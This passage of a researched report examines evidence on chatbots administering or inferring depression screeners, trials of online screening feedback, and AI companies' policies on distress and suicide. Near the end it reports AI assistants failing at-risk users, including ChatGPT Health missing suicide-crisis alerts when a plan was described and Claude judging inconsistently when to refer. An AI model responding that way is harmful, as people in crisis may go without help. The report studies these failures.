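The Beck chatbot agreed only moderately with a different form, the PHQ-9 (kappa 0.43, correlation 0.45), but did well when compared with a diagnosis. HopeBot's results closely matched those of a form, but its accuracy is unknown.

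The Beck result is probably too favourable. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 because it worked best for these same 115 people. At the usual cut-off of 4, the chatbot would have flagged 22 of the 28 people with depression and two of the others. The study also left out anyone whose main problem was a different mental disorder. Depression is easier to tell from good mental health than from anxiety or trauma, and people with any of these could use a public chatbot. Because only 28 people had depression, the true sensitivity at the cut-off of 3 could be from about 73% to 96%.

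The study also can't show that the conversation caused the difference, because the chatbot used the Beck questions and the form used the PHQ-9. The printed Beck screener might have done as well as the chatbot. A separate group of 67 people answered the Beck questions both ways, but the paper compares only their satisfaction, which was slightly higher for the chatbot.

### Rewritten questions and open interviews

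Heavier rewriting seems to reduce agreement with the original questionnaires. In a 2025 study of 200 people, included in a review by Morales Gil and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 wrote its own versions of the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety screener. The intraclass correlations with the originals were 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. Both were lower than HopeBot's, though the comparison is rough because the samples differed. The best cut-off for the rewritten anxiety questions was 6.5, well below the GAD-7's usual 10, so a chatbot that rewrote the questions but kept the old cut-off could miss many anxious people.

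Some newer systems replace the questionnaire with an open interview. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer called Alba. It asked 15 to 20 open questions and was more accurate than standard questionnaires for eight of nine diagnoses, according to Lund University.

However, the "correct" diagnoses were those that participants said a clinician had given them in the past. People who know their diagnosis can mention it in an open interview, or describe themselves in its terms, but they can't do so on a tick-box form. Some participants may also have recovered since being diagnosed. They had filled in the questionnaires earlier, for a separate study, so the questionnaires and Alba were not compared under quite the same conditions.

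*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check. Its system interviewed people in Persian with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two psychologists read the transcripts without seeing the model's conclusions. The system and the psychologists agreed in 79.6% of cases on whether the transcript supported any diagnosis, compared with 65.4% for a simpler set-up in which the same model worked from basic instructions. But the psychologists could judge only what the interview had covered, so if the model never asked about mania, they couldn't detect it either.

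There is less evidence on suicide questions. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an earlier system, MAGI, in which a model could rephrase questions from the MINI diagnostic interview. Its tests with people covered suicide risk. Two of the suicide studies in the review by Morales Gil and colleagues used written scenarios instead of human participants. In one, three leading models rated possible replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than experts did.

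These studies do not show that a model can administer the C-SSRS, where misreading an answer has more serious consequences than on the PHQ-9. If a model mistook a hesitant yes about suicidal thoughts for a no, it would skip the questions on method, intention and plan.

A chatbot can also leave suicide out of the questionnaire. SouLLMate, a prototype described in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, gives the PHQ-8 and has a separate feature for detecting suicide risk. That feature needs its own validation.

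### Inferring a score from conversation

The most promising results for inferring depression severity from conversation come from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Users filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model to estimate each person's total score from their first week of messages. They had real scores for 3,111 people and added 2,413 others whose scores AI models had estimated.

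In a test on 422 new users, the model's estimates were off by 4.0 points on average. At a cut-off of 10, it flagged 92% of the people who had scored 10 or more on the form and correctly cleared 64% of the rest. Of those it flagged, 91% had scored 10 or more, but a program that flagged everybody would have been right about 80% of the time, because that share of the test group had scored that high.

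The model's estimates were also skewed towards the middle of the scale. Of 29 people with minimal symptoms, it put only one in the right band and ten in the moderate band or higher. It rated 51 of the 127 severe cases as severe. It would therefore usually overestimate symptoms in users who were doing fine and often underestimate them in users who were severely depressed.

Most users of a general-purpose assistant are less depressed than Ash's users. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users in the study by Sehgal and colleagues scored 10 or more. If Ash's model worked equally well on 1,000 such people, it would correctly flag 230 and wrongly flag 270, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct. Its actual results would probably be worse, because people also use ChatGPT for things like recipes and spreadsheets. Sehgal and colleagues found sustained self-blame or hopelessness in only 2.0%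 of high scorers' conversations, compared with 0.7% of other users' conversations. This helps explain why their best classifier did little better than guessing.

Models that infer depression can also rely on the wrong cues or work for only some groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite evidence that many models trained on one widely used set of interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts, not from what participants said. In another study they cite, a model's estimates from Facebook posts correlated at 0.39 with White participants' questionnaire scores but at only 0.13 with Black participants' scores.

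All the researchers behind the Ash study work for Slingshot AI and own shares in it, which they acknowledge. They also report the model's weak results for people with minimal and severe symptoms. A test on another company's users would be more independent.

### Asking compared with inferring

Chatbots that ask the questions produce scores much closer to the questionnaire's than those that estimate them from conversation. HopeBot, which asked the questions, differed from the questionnaire by 1.3 points on average, while estimates from Ash conversations differed by 4.0. The comparison favours HopeBot because its participants answered twice in one session and had a narrower range of symptoms. Even so, the nine questions take only three minutes, so someone who asks whether they are depressed has little reason to accept a rough estimate instead.

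Inferring scores from messages makes more sense for people who have stopped answering questionnaires. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study of a mental-health app in which people whose depression didn't improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better. A service that relied on completed forms would overestimate how well its patients were doing. Estimates from the messages of people who stopped could prompt staff to contact them. But the model's average error is almost 5 points, the change clinicians generally treat as meaningful, so staff can't yet rely on it for this.

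A chatbot could combine a questionnaire with conversation. When Tieleman and colleagues had another language model compare 750 users' conversations with their questionnaires, it found direct contradictions in 10% of cases, and in a third of cases with minimal scores. Someone might tap "not at all" for sleep problems and then write about lying awake until four. A form can't detect this, but a chatbot could ask which answer is right. It would have to ask neutrally and keep the original score on record, or the question would become another way of leading the user.

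### What a sound validation would need

In a convincing test, researchers would recruit people who had just asked a chatbot whether they were depressed, including those with severe symptoms, little education or other disorders. They would randomly assign participants to the standard form or the chatbot, and set the cut-off score before seeing any results. Within two weeks, a clinician who didn't know the scores would interview everyone, including low scorers.

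Such a study would have to be much larger than those so far. If the chatbot's true sensitivity is 85%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would require 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196 people with major depression. If a quarter of participants were depressed, researchers would have to interview about 784 people who had used the chatbot, plus a similar number who had used the form. At the same rate, a sample the size of HopeBot's would include about 33 depressed people, giving a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way.

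The researchers would also need to read transcripts and score the replies themselves, to tell badly worded questions from badly scored answers, and to account for everyone who dropped out or whose session the chatbot cut short. Mohammadi and colleagues' system stops the interview when someone discloses an urgent danger, shows a fixed referral message and alerts a human. That is sensible, but the analysis left out four people whose interviews were stopped this way. Accuracy figures that omit the people in most danger can't show how well a screener works for them.

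Even a good result would apply only to the chatbot version tested. A health service can keep the same model and wording indefinitely, and before an update it can run stored replies through the new model to see whether the scores change. This check wouldn't show whether the new model asks the questions differently, so the service would also need to test it in some new conversations.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to validate because its model changes often and each conversation is different. It can avoid most of these errors by linking to the standard form or, where copyright terms allow, by showing the original questions with four answer buttons under each. The user can still talk to the chatbot before and after completing the form. The assistant should explain an item only if the user asks, and should still let the user choose the answer.

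## What people do, and how they fare, after seeing their score

The argument's third premise is that a score leads people to more help than they would otherwise get, and its fourth is that the questions and the score do little harm. In the main online trials, everyone filled in a questionnaire and was then randomly assigned by computer to see the result or not. These trials show what seeing the result adds for people who have already answered the questions, but not whether asking the questions was worthwhile or whether a conversation would have done more.

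### How a score could help or hurt

In *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, Sikorski (2025) bases the case for benefit on the Common Sense Model, a theory from 1980 about how people respond to symptoms. According to this theory, people who feel unwell first form their own beliefs about what the problem is, its cause, how long it will last, how it will affect their lives and whether anything can be done about it. Someone who blames months of exhaustion on a stressful job has no reason to see a doctor about depression. A high score gives the problem a name, and a link to treatment suggests that something can be done about it.

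The same label could make things worse for someone who reads it alone. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* suggests that a result from a website may seem like a diagnosis and make people feel hopeless, and hopelessness is a known risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Being told to arrange care may also overwhelm someone struggling to get through the day. In a clinic, a professional could notice these reactions and respond. Doctors might also diagnose and treat people who score high but don't have depression.

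Sikorski and two colleagues interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the German trial DISCOVER. Some were relieved to learn that their problem was real and that they were not alone with it. Others felt sad, or blamed themselves for not having taken it seriously sooner. Some rejected the result. For a few, the questions themselves brought back distressing memories. The interviewees were volunteers looking back after six months, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these reactions are.

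### The DISCOVER trial

From January 2021 to January 2022, 4,878 people in Germany completed the PHQ-9 online for a study advertised as being about stress and well-being. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had not been diagnosed with depression or treated for it in the past year. About 63% of those whom interviewers later reached by telephone had major depression.

A computer randomly assigned the 1,178 people to three groups. One group saw only a thank-you note and information about the follow-up surveys. The second saw standard feedback, which reported "significant depressive symptoms", advised them to see a professional for a diagnosis, explained depression and its treatment, and linked to a service for booking an appointment within two weeks. The third saw a tailored version that mentioned their own symptoms and took account of their treatment preferences, health insurance and where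 they lived. Statutory insurance in Germany covers treatment for depression, so cost was less of a barrier than it is in some countries.

Sikorski gives these results after six months:

| Six months after screening | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 3.4 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Received a depression diagnosis | 13% | 16% | 17% |
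| Started psychotherapy or antidepressants | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Contacted a doctor or mental health professional | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Sought support from friends, family or a self-help group | 66% | 63% | 68% |
| Looked for information | 54% | 54% | 56% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The average score fell from 14.8 at the start to about 11 at the end, which is still a positive screen. Almost three-quarters of participants had not started treatment.

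The trial can't rule out a modest effect on whether people start treatment. Across the two feedback groups, 28.8% started treatment, compared with 25.2% of those who saw no feedback. With this sample size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 percentage points in favour of no feedback to 9 points in favour of feedback. In *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, Klee, Sikorski and colleagues (2025) adjusted for differences between participants and estimated that the odds of starting treatment were 35% higher after standard feedback and 40% higher after tailored feedback than after no feedback, but neither estimate was statistically significant.

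The result for symptoms is clearer. Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, tailored feedback would have lowered symptom scores by only about one point more than no feedback, far less than the 5-point drop clinicians look for.

All three groups improved, but that doesn't show that the questionnaire helped. People entered the trial because their scores were high on a particular day, and many would have scored lower later without any help. A company that gave its chatbot's users the PHQ-9 twice would probably see a similar fall among those who scored high the first time, and could easily mistake it for a benefit of the chatbot.

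An average effect of almost zero could also mean that some people benefited while others got worse. In *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) checked this by training machine-learning models on half of the participants to predict who would do better with feedback, then testing the predictions on the other half. They found no group whose symptoms responded differently. However, the models predicted changes in depression poorly, so they could have missed a small group.

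Feedback did not clearly save money either. Kreis, König and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, found no significant difference between the groups in the costs of healthcare and lost work over the six months, or in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life.

### Why the result changed so little

Before seeing any feedback, 41% of participants thought they were depressed and another 46% thought they might be. The Common Sense Model predicts that feedback most benefits people who don't already suspect they are depressed, and the trial included few of them. People who ask a chatbot "am I depressed?" usually suspect it already too.

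Chatbot users may also differ from DISCOVER's participants, who had not asked for a depression test. People who do ask may be more willing to act on the result. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* suggests that the trial may therefore have underestimated needless diagnosis and treatment, but it could equally have underestimated the benefits for the same reason.

About 95% of participants opened the feedback and almost 60% downloaded it, but only about a third clicked on any of the links or information boxes. A chatbot could ask what the person thinks of the result and help them write to a doctor. It is unknown whether that would lead more people to treatment, because DISCOVER tested a web page.

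The group without feedback also answered nine questions about depression and was asked whether they thought they had it. A few days later, an interviewer phoned to ask about their symptoms in more detail. In the follow-up interviews, people often said that the questions, more than the result, had made them notice how bad things were. If the questions prompted people to seek help, all three groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not have shown it. Sikorski acknowledges that the design could not separate the effects of the questions, the feedback and taking part in a study.

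The score alone can't explain the disappointing result, because the feedback also included a referral, information about treatment and a way to book an appointment. Together, these did little better than a thank-you note. This suggests that plain referral may also do little, at least when it is a single page of advice.

People's beliefs about their symptoms made more difference to whether they started treatment than seeing feedback did. In the analysis by Klee and colleagues, 35.8% of those who thought they were depressed started treatment, compared with 20.4% of those who said "maybe" or "no". People who were more confident that treatment could help were also more likely to start it, with 19% higher odds for each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10.

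This suggests that a chatbot might do more good by discussing someone's doubts about treatment than by presenting the score more attractively. But people who trust treatment may differ in other ways, such as having found it helpful before, so changing someone's mind might not change what they do. In the machine-learning analysis, however, people with more faith in treatment seemed to improve less if they received feedback. That analysis was exploratory, and it would be premature to design a chatbot around either finding.

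### False alarms and needless treatment

To find out whether false alarms led to needless care, the DISCOVER researchers checked whether people without major depression at the first interview later reported a diagnosis of depression or burnout, or started treatment. They also counted people whose symptoms, emotional response to their symptoms or suicidal thoughts had become worse. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* gives these rates for the 948 people who followed the trial's procedures and answered at least one follow-up survey:

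| Possible harm | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without major depression at the start | 3.5% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Treatment without major depression at the start | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Depression clearly worse at 1 month | 2.9% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Depression clearly worse at 6 months | 6.8% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Stronger emotional response to symptoms at 1 month | 2.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
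| Stronger emotional response to symptoms at 6 months | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts at 1 month | 6.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| More frequent suicidal thoughts at 6 months | 9.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

Feedback did not significantly increase diagnosis or treatment among people without major depression. This is the best available answer to the objection that online tests send healthy people for treatment, but it is weaker than it looks because feedback did not clearly increase treatment among depressed people either. A chatbot that persuaded more people to see a doctor could increase treatment in both groups.

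The rates in the first two rows are shares of everyone interviewed, including people who did have major depression, so they are also lower than the risk to a person with a false alarm. Of the 306 people across the three groups who had a false alarm, 35 (11%) later reported a diagnosis and 64 (21%) started treatment. Some of that treatment may have been appropriate, since a person without major depression can still have an anxiety disorder or a milder form of depression.

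The trial provides no evidence about false reassurance, because everyone in it had scored 10 or more. It also didn't measure distress right after people saw their result. The first follow-up came a month later, when any initial shock could have passed. In the interviews, people often described such a shock, though many said relief or hope soon outweighed it. At six months, researchers asked all participants whether the study had affected them badly. Only nine said it had, eight of whom had received feedback.

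### Suicidal thoughts one month later

The only statistically significant difference in the table is in suicidal thoughts, and it is worrying. A month after screening, 37 of 300 people who saw standard feedback reported more frequent suicidal thoughts than at the start, compared with 20 of 312 who saw no feedback. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.24. If feedback caused the whole difference, it led to more frequent suicidal thoughts in about one in 17 people who received it.

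There are several reasons to doubt that it did. The researchers did not design the trial to answer this question, and they planned the analysis only after the trial had begun. They made 16 comparisons between feedback and no feedback and did not correct for the number of tests, because they thought missing a harm would be worse than raising a false alarm. If feedback had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result in the harmful direction. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. The result (p = 0.01) would also not be significant after a standard correction for 16 tests.

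The measure was also crude because it relied on item 9 alone. Someone who went from "not at all" to "several days" counted as worse even if they had developed only passive thoughts about death. When the researchers included everyone and assumed that all those who dropped out had got worse, the relative risk fell to 1.26 and was no longer significant (p = 0.07). That assumption is extreme, and their other checks supported the original result.

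The no-feedback group may also have had a small advantage by chance. At the start, 19% of that group had suicidal thoughts on more than half the days, compared with 13% of the standard-feedback group. In every group, people who reported thoughts this frequent saw the page of urgent advice, so a larger share of the no-feedback group saw it, though nobody knows whether it had any effect.

At one month, 8.1% of the tailored-feedback group had more frequent suicidal thoughts. This rate lay between those of the other two groups, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback could easily be due to chance. At six months the tailored group had the highest rate of the three, though again not significantly so. These results therefore don't show that tailored feedback is safe and standard feedback is dangerous. With both feedback groups combined, 10.2% had more frequent suicidal thoughts at one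 month, compared with 6.4% without feedback, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

The finding is too weak to show that seeing a high score causes suicidal thoughts, but the possibility is serious enough that a developer could reasonably check on users after giving them a high score, including those who answered "not at all" to item 9. A larger trial could settle the question if it measured suicidal thoughts properly and soon after participants saw their scores.

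### An Australian trial of depression and social anxiety feedback

Batterham and colleagues ran an earlier online trial in Australia, recruiting adults through Facebook in 2014. People took a long survey about either depression or social anxiety (a strong fear of being judged by others). Of the 2,773 who agreed to a follow-up, some saw their result and others didn't. The result appeared as a traffic light showing low, medium or high risk, with links to suitable information and treatment.

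The people who saw no result still received general advice to contact a doctor, a helpline or an online service if they were worried about their mental health. The trial is therefore a better test of what a score adds to a plain referral than DISCOVER, although everyone had answered the questions.

Three months later, depression feedback had made no significant difference to whether people had seen a doctor or mental health professional, and had not changed their depression scores. Social anxiety feedback seemed to do slight harm, because people who received it sought professional help a little less often than the others and were less inclined to seek it in future. This may be because social anxiety makes people avoid meeting strangers and a warning about it strengthens that urge. Others may have used the online programmes recommended in the feedback and felt less need for a professional,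 although their symptoms did not improve more than those of the comparison group.

Only about a third of participants answered the follow-up survey, and those who had seen their result were less likely to answer. Choi, Milne and colleagues (2018) point out in *Impact of Mental Health Screening on Promoting Immediate Online Help-Seeking* that this could have biased the results. For instance, people who found help after seeing their score might have been less interested in another survey. The researchers also made 34 comparisons, and three were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The social anxiety result is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it may not apply to depression.

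Unlike DISCOVER, this trial included people with low scores and told them they were unlikely to have the condition. These people were slightly less likely to use professional services than similar people who got no feedback, but this could easily be due to chance. It is weak evidence that the false reassurance discussed earlier might make people less likely to seek help.

### High rates of help-seeking without a comparison

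Studies without a comparison group make online tests look much more useful. Choi and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, of a screening website for university students, 42% of those who screened positive asked for a referral to the campus clinic. In the other, of a depression-screening app, about 38% of users with high scores and no previous diagnosis said they had consulted a professional within a month. *Do Online Mental Health Services Improve Help-Seeking for Young People?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 75.4% of students said screening had strengthened their decision to see a professional.

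DISCOVER shows why such figures can mislead. Among the people who never saw their result, 41% contacted a doctor or mental health professional within six months. Without this comparison group, the researchers might have credited the feedback for a similar rate among people who did see their result. The app may have prompted some of its users to seek help, and they had only one month to do so, so the comparison isn't exact. But people who download a depression test are often already thinking about getting help, and might have sought it without the test.

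People's own accounts of what influenced them have a similar weakness. A student who decides to see a counsellor just after using a screening website may honestly credit the website, even if they would have gone anyway.

Choi and colleagues ran a trial to find out whether the style of feedback matters. They offered 549 adults an app called Mindgauge, with questionnaires on symptoms, well-being and resilience. The app randomly presented results either in comparison with other people's scores or in a humorous way. It gave the 318 people with middling or poor results a link to further help, and the humorous version made no significant difference to how many of them clicked the link.

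The choice of questionnaire seemed to matter more. Among people with middling or poor well-being scores, 62% clicked the link, compared with only 35% of those with at least moderate symptoms and 26% of those with middling or low resilience. An invitation to improve one's well-being may be easier to accept than a warning about symptoms. However, users chose which questionnaires to take, and the links led to different resources, so the wording may not explain the difference. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone received care. The trial had no group that saw only a score, so it can't show whether either style was better than the score alone.

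### What people search for after an online test

Search records let researchers follow people without relying on them to answer follow-up surveys. One study used them to follow 126,060 people who had reached an online mental health test through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The researchers classified the tests by what they showed users, such as a suggested diagnosis or a referral to a crisis service, and examined what the users searched for afterwards.

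In one study, people who used a test that referred them to in-person care later searched for ways to end their lives at a 73% higher rate than people who used other tests (hazard ratio 1.73, p = 0.007). *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* cites this study as consistent with its own result on suicidal thoughts.

The two findings come from different kinds of study. DISCOVER assigned people to feedback at random, whereas the Bing users ended up on different websites for their own reasons. Someone in crisis may choose a different test from someone who is curious, and some websites may recommend in-person care only to people with severe symptoms. In either case, the referral would indicate who was already at risk rather than cause the later searches. Models based on a test's content also did poorly at predicting who would make such searches, scoring 0.60 on a scale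 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even if the referral did cause some of the harm, that would not be a reason to replace a questionnaire with a plain referral, which also tells people to seek care. Leaving out the referral would be dangerous when the evidence is so uncertain, because some people who need care would never hear about it.

*The trajectories of online mental health information seeking* (Lekkas, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) matched three years of Bing searches by 7,572 people to their results on tests they had taken on the website of Mental Health America, an American charity. After a test, people often went on to search for information about treatment, diagnosis or suicide. Some shifts to searches showing suicidal intent were associated with low-risk results.

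This fits the earlier evidence that a reassuring answer doesn't reliably mean a person is safe. It doesn't show that the reassurance did any harm, because people often take such a test when they are getting worse, and their searches might have changed in the same way without it. Lekkas and colleagues say further research is needed to establish whether the tests cause any of these changes.

### When a doctor sees the score too

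Feedback might work better when the person is about to see a professional. The idea for DISCOVER came partly from an earlier German trial in which some heart patients received written feedback after a PHQ-9. The feedback compared their symptoms with those of the general population, recommended next steps and gave contact details for a local clinic. According to *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening*, patients who received this feedback had less severe depression six months later than those who received no such feedback. The researchers suspected that knowing the result had encouraged patients to manage their depression actively.

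The benefit was less clear when members of the same research group tried the approach in ordinary general practice. Löwe, Scherer and colleagues (2024) report the trial, GET.FEEDBACK.GP, in *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening*. In 64 German practices, 8,129 patients filled in the PHQ-9 while waiting to see their doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 1,027 undiagnosed patients with scores of 10 or more to three groups. The result went to nobody in the first group, only the doctor in the second, and both the doctor and the patient in the third.

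Staff delivered the feedback in sealed envelopes before the consultation, according to *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*. The patient's letter included the result, information about depression and a recommendation to mention the result to the doctor.

Six months later, average scores had fallen by 4.2 points when neither the patient nor the doctor was told the result, by 4.2 when only the doctor was told, and by 4.9 when both were told. The differences were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.13). When both were told, the drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 points larger than with no feedback to slightly smaller. Löwe and colleagues saw no increase in suicidality in any group.

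Comparing the first two groups shows that telling the doctor patients' scores made no difference to their recovery, even though the doctor was about to see them. A health service should therefore not assume that sending a chatbot's scores to its staff will help patients.

Sikorski reports that when patients knew the result too, they communicated better with their doctors about depression and were more likely to be offered psychotherapy. Symptoms may also have fallen more among women, people who had been depressed before and people without an addiction. These subgroup results come from a trial with no clear overall effect, so another trial would have to confirm them.

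Sikorski suggests several reasons why feedback might do more in a surgery than on a website. The patient is already with a professional, and being given a questionnaire in the waiting room shows them that the doctor is willing to talk about mental health. Someone who sees a score online still has to make an appointment and raise the subject, which may be hard if they feel ashamed. Sikorski suggests adding telephone or chat-based counselling straight after an online result. A service chatbot could offer this by passing the conversation to a member of staff, but a general-purpose assistant could not.

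### Treatment instead of another referral

The strongest recent result comes from *Population-Based RCT of a Digital Cognitive-Behavioural Guided Self-Help Intervention* (2026). Researchers assessed 39,194 students at 26 American colleges for anxiety, depression and eating disorders, then randomly assigned 6,205 students who had one of these problems, or were at high risk, to two groups. They offered one group guided self-help on a smartphone, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They referred the other group to their college's usual care.

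Students offered the self-help programme had 20% lower odds of having a mental disorder at six weeks, 23% lower odds at six months and 18% lower odds after two years, according to HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* (2026).

Both groups had been screened, so the trial tested the benefit of offering treatment to people with high scores, not the benefit of the questionnaire. It also combined three kinds of disorder, so the effect on depression alone may have been larger or smaller. But it suggests that offering treatment after a positive screen is better than giving another page of advice. A health service could have its chatbot offer suitable users a tested treatment programme straight away. A general-purpose assistant could tell people about such programmes, but the students' results don't show that a link, or coping exercises the assistant made up,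 would work as well.

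## Screener, plain referral or supportive conversation

Offering a questionnaire is worthwhile only if it does more good than what the chatbot would otherwise say. Without one, the large general-purpose assistants usually respond with a mix of sympathetic conversation and advice to see a professional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published accounts of how their assistants should respond to distress. In these accounts, none of the companies tells its assistant to offer the PHQ-9 or any other screener, and none forbids it.

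### How assistants respond to possible depression

Anthropic gives the most detail because it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that its model Claude receives before each conversation in the company's apps. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude that it cannot diagnose anyone but can suggest seeing a doctor or psychiatrist for a diagnosis. The September prompt for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, is stricter and tells Claude not to call someone's feelings "depression", or give them any other diagnostic name, unless the person has used the label first.

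Claude can discuss depression with a user who writes "I think I might be depressed," because the user has already used the label. If a user complains only of poor sleep, Claude could hardly offer a depression questionnaire without naming the condition, so the rule in effect prevents the unprompted offers that would amount to mass screening. It also prevents Claude from mentioning depression as one possible explanation, as an alert clinician might. Claude can still describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist.

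Neither prompt would obviously stop Claude from going through the PHQ-9 with a user who asked for it. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should help by default and refuse only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. Under the same prompt, it should avoid asking more than one question per reply, which suits a questionnaire given one item at a time. So a user can probably get the questionnaire, but only if they know it exists. Both models already have successors, whose instructions may differ.

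OpenAI has published less about ordinary depression. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work on psychosis and mania, on suicide and self-harm, and on emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI gave psychosis and mania priority over depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute depression. Someone who is moderately depressed but not suicidal, like many people who would score between 10 and 14 on the PHQ-9, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

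Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google's assistant, Gemini, shows a panel headed "Help is available" when a conversation suggests that the user may need mental health information. They do not mention a questionnaire, although Google put one in its American search results in 2017.

Instructions and company posts don't show what assistants do in practice. Sehgal and colleagues counted how often ChatGPT advised people to seek help, but did not report how often it offered a questionnaire. Researchers could test this by sending "I think I might be depressed" to each assistant a few hundred times and counting the replies that link to a screener, start asking its questions or do neither. The independent tests described below focus on emergencies instead.

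### How assistants respond to suicidal statements

All three companies direct suicidal users to crisis services. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an international directory elsewhere. Gemini shows a "one-touch" panel for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line. Jones Bell and Richardson say this option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

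A separate detection system can show Claude's users a banner that offers helplines and, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a safety plan from a nonprofit called Koko. A safety plan is a short personal guide that lists someone's warning signs, what helps them cope, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Koko's version takes about five minutes. Like a questionnaire, it has a fixed series of steps, but the person finishes with a plan to follow instead of a score.

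The companies are already inferring risk from ordinary conversation. They use the estimate to decide when to offer help, but don't show it to the user. This is much safer than telling someone they are at high or low risk, because the signal is weak and a false alarm only means the user sees an unneeded banner. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because suicidal conversations are so rare that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag harmless ones. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which carry relevant context from one conversation to later ones.

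Claude Opus 5's instructions come closest to ruling out a screener. Anthropic tells Claude to "avoid asking safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental-health crisis, and to express its concern directly and offer resources. This seems to exclude the C-SSRS, whose questions about method, intention and plan are safety assessment questions. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such line, so the rule may not apply to all of Anthropic's models.

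The prompt doesn't explain the rule, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Detailed questions may make a user who has just admitted to wanting to die feel interrogated, and could delay them in reaching a human. A general-purpose assistant also has no staff to send if the answers are alarming. But someone who plans to kill themselves tonight needs different advice from someone who sometimes wishes they wouldn't wake up, and Claude can't always tell them apart without asking, as NHS England expects practitioners to do. A single gentle question about whether the person is in immediate danger might be better than a full questionnaire or no questions at all.

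The rule also creates a problem for the PHQ-9. If a user asks Claude Opus 5 for the questionnaire and answers "nearly every day" to item 9, Claude may suspect a crisis, and its instructions then discourage the follow-up questions that such an answer requires. Claude could offer resources immediately, but it would not know whether the user meant passive thoughts of death, self-harm or a plan. This is another reason for an assistant to link to the standard form with its own follow-up page, or to use the PHQ-8 and discuss suicide separately.

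### How well the assistants follow these policies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests show that their newer models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm better. OpenAI reported that 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations complied with its policy, up from 77% for the previous version. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

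Newer models don't always handle conversations about suicide better than older ones. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm when it released them in June 2026, and it largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt. The company found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in its tests of user well-being.

All these figures measure replies against a standard that the company chose. Even the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. More importantly, a reply can fully meet the standard and still have no effect. The scores don't show whether the user phoned the helpline, spoke to a friend or closed the window.

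Outside testers have found less consistency. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on medical scenarios ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. They ran each scenario in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and gender. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the service triggered its suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when the user described a specific plan for self-harm. The C-SSRS treats having a plan as high risk, so a fixed rule would have caught the cases with a plan that the model missed.

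Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Claude with accounts that posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. Claude reliably provided crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and it held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. It did less well in conversations that were not emergencies. Common Sense Media concluded that Claude could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer, and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Anthropic requires users to be adults, so the test doesn't reflect intended use, but an assistant faces the same difficulty with a depressed adult. Offering a questionnaire would add another option to a choice that the assistant already makes unevenly.

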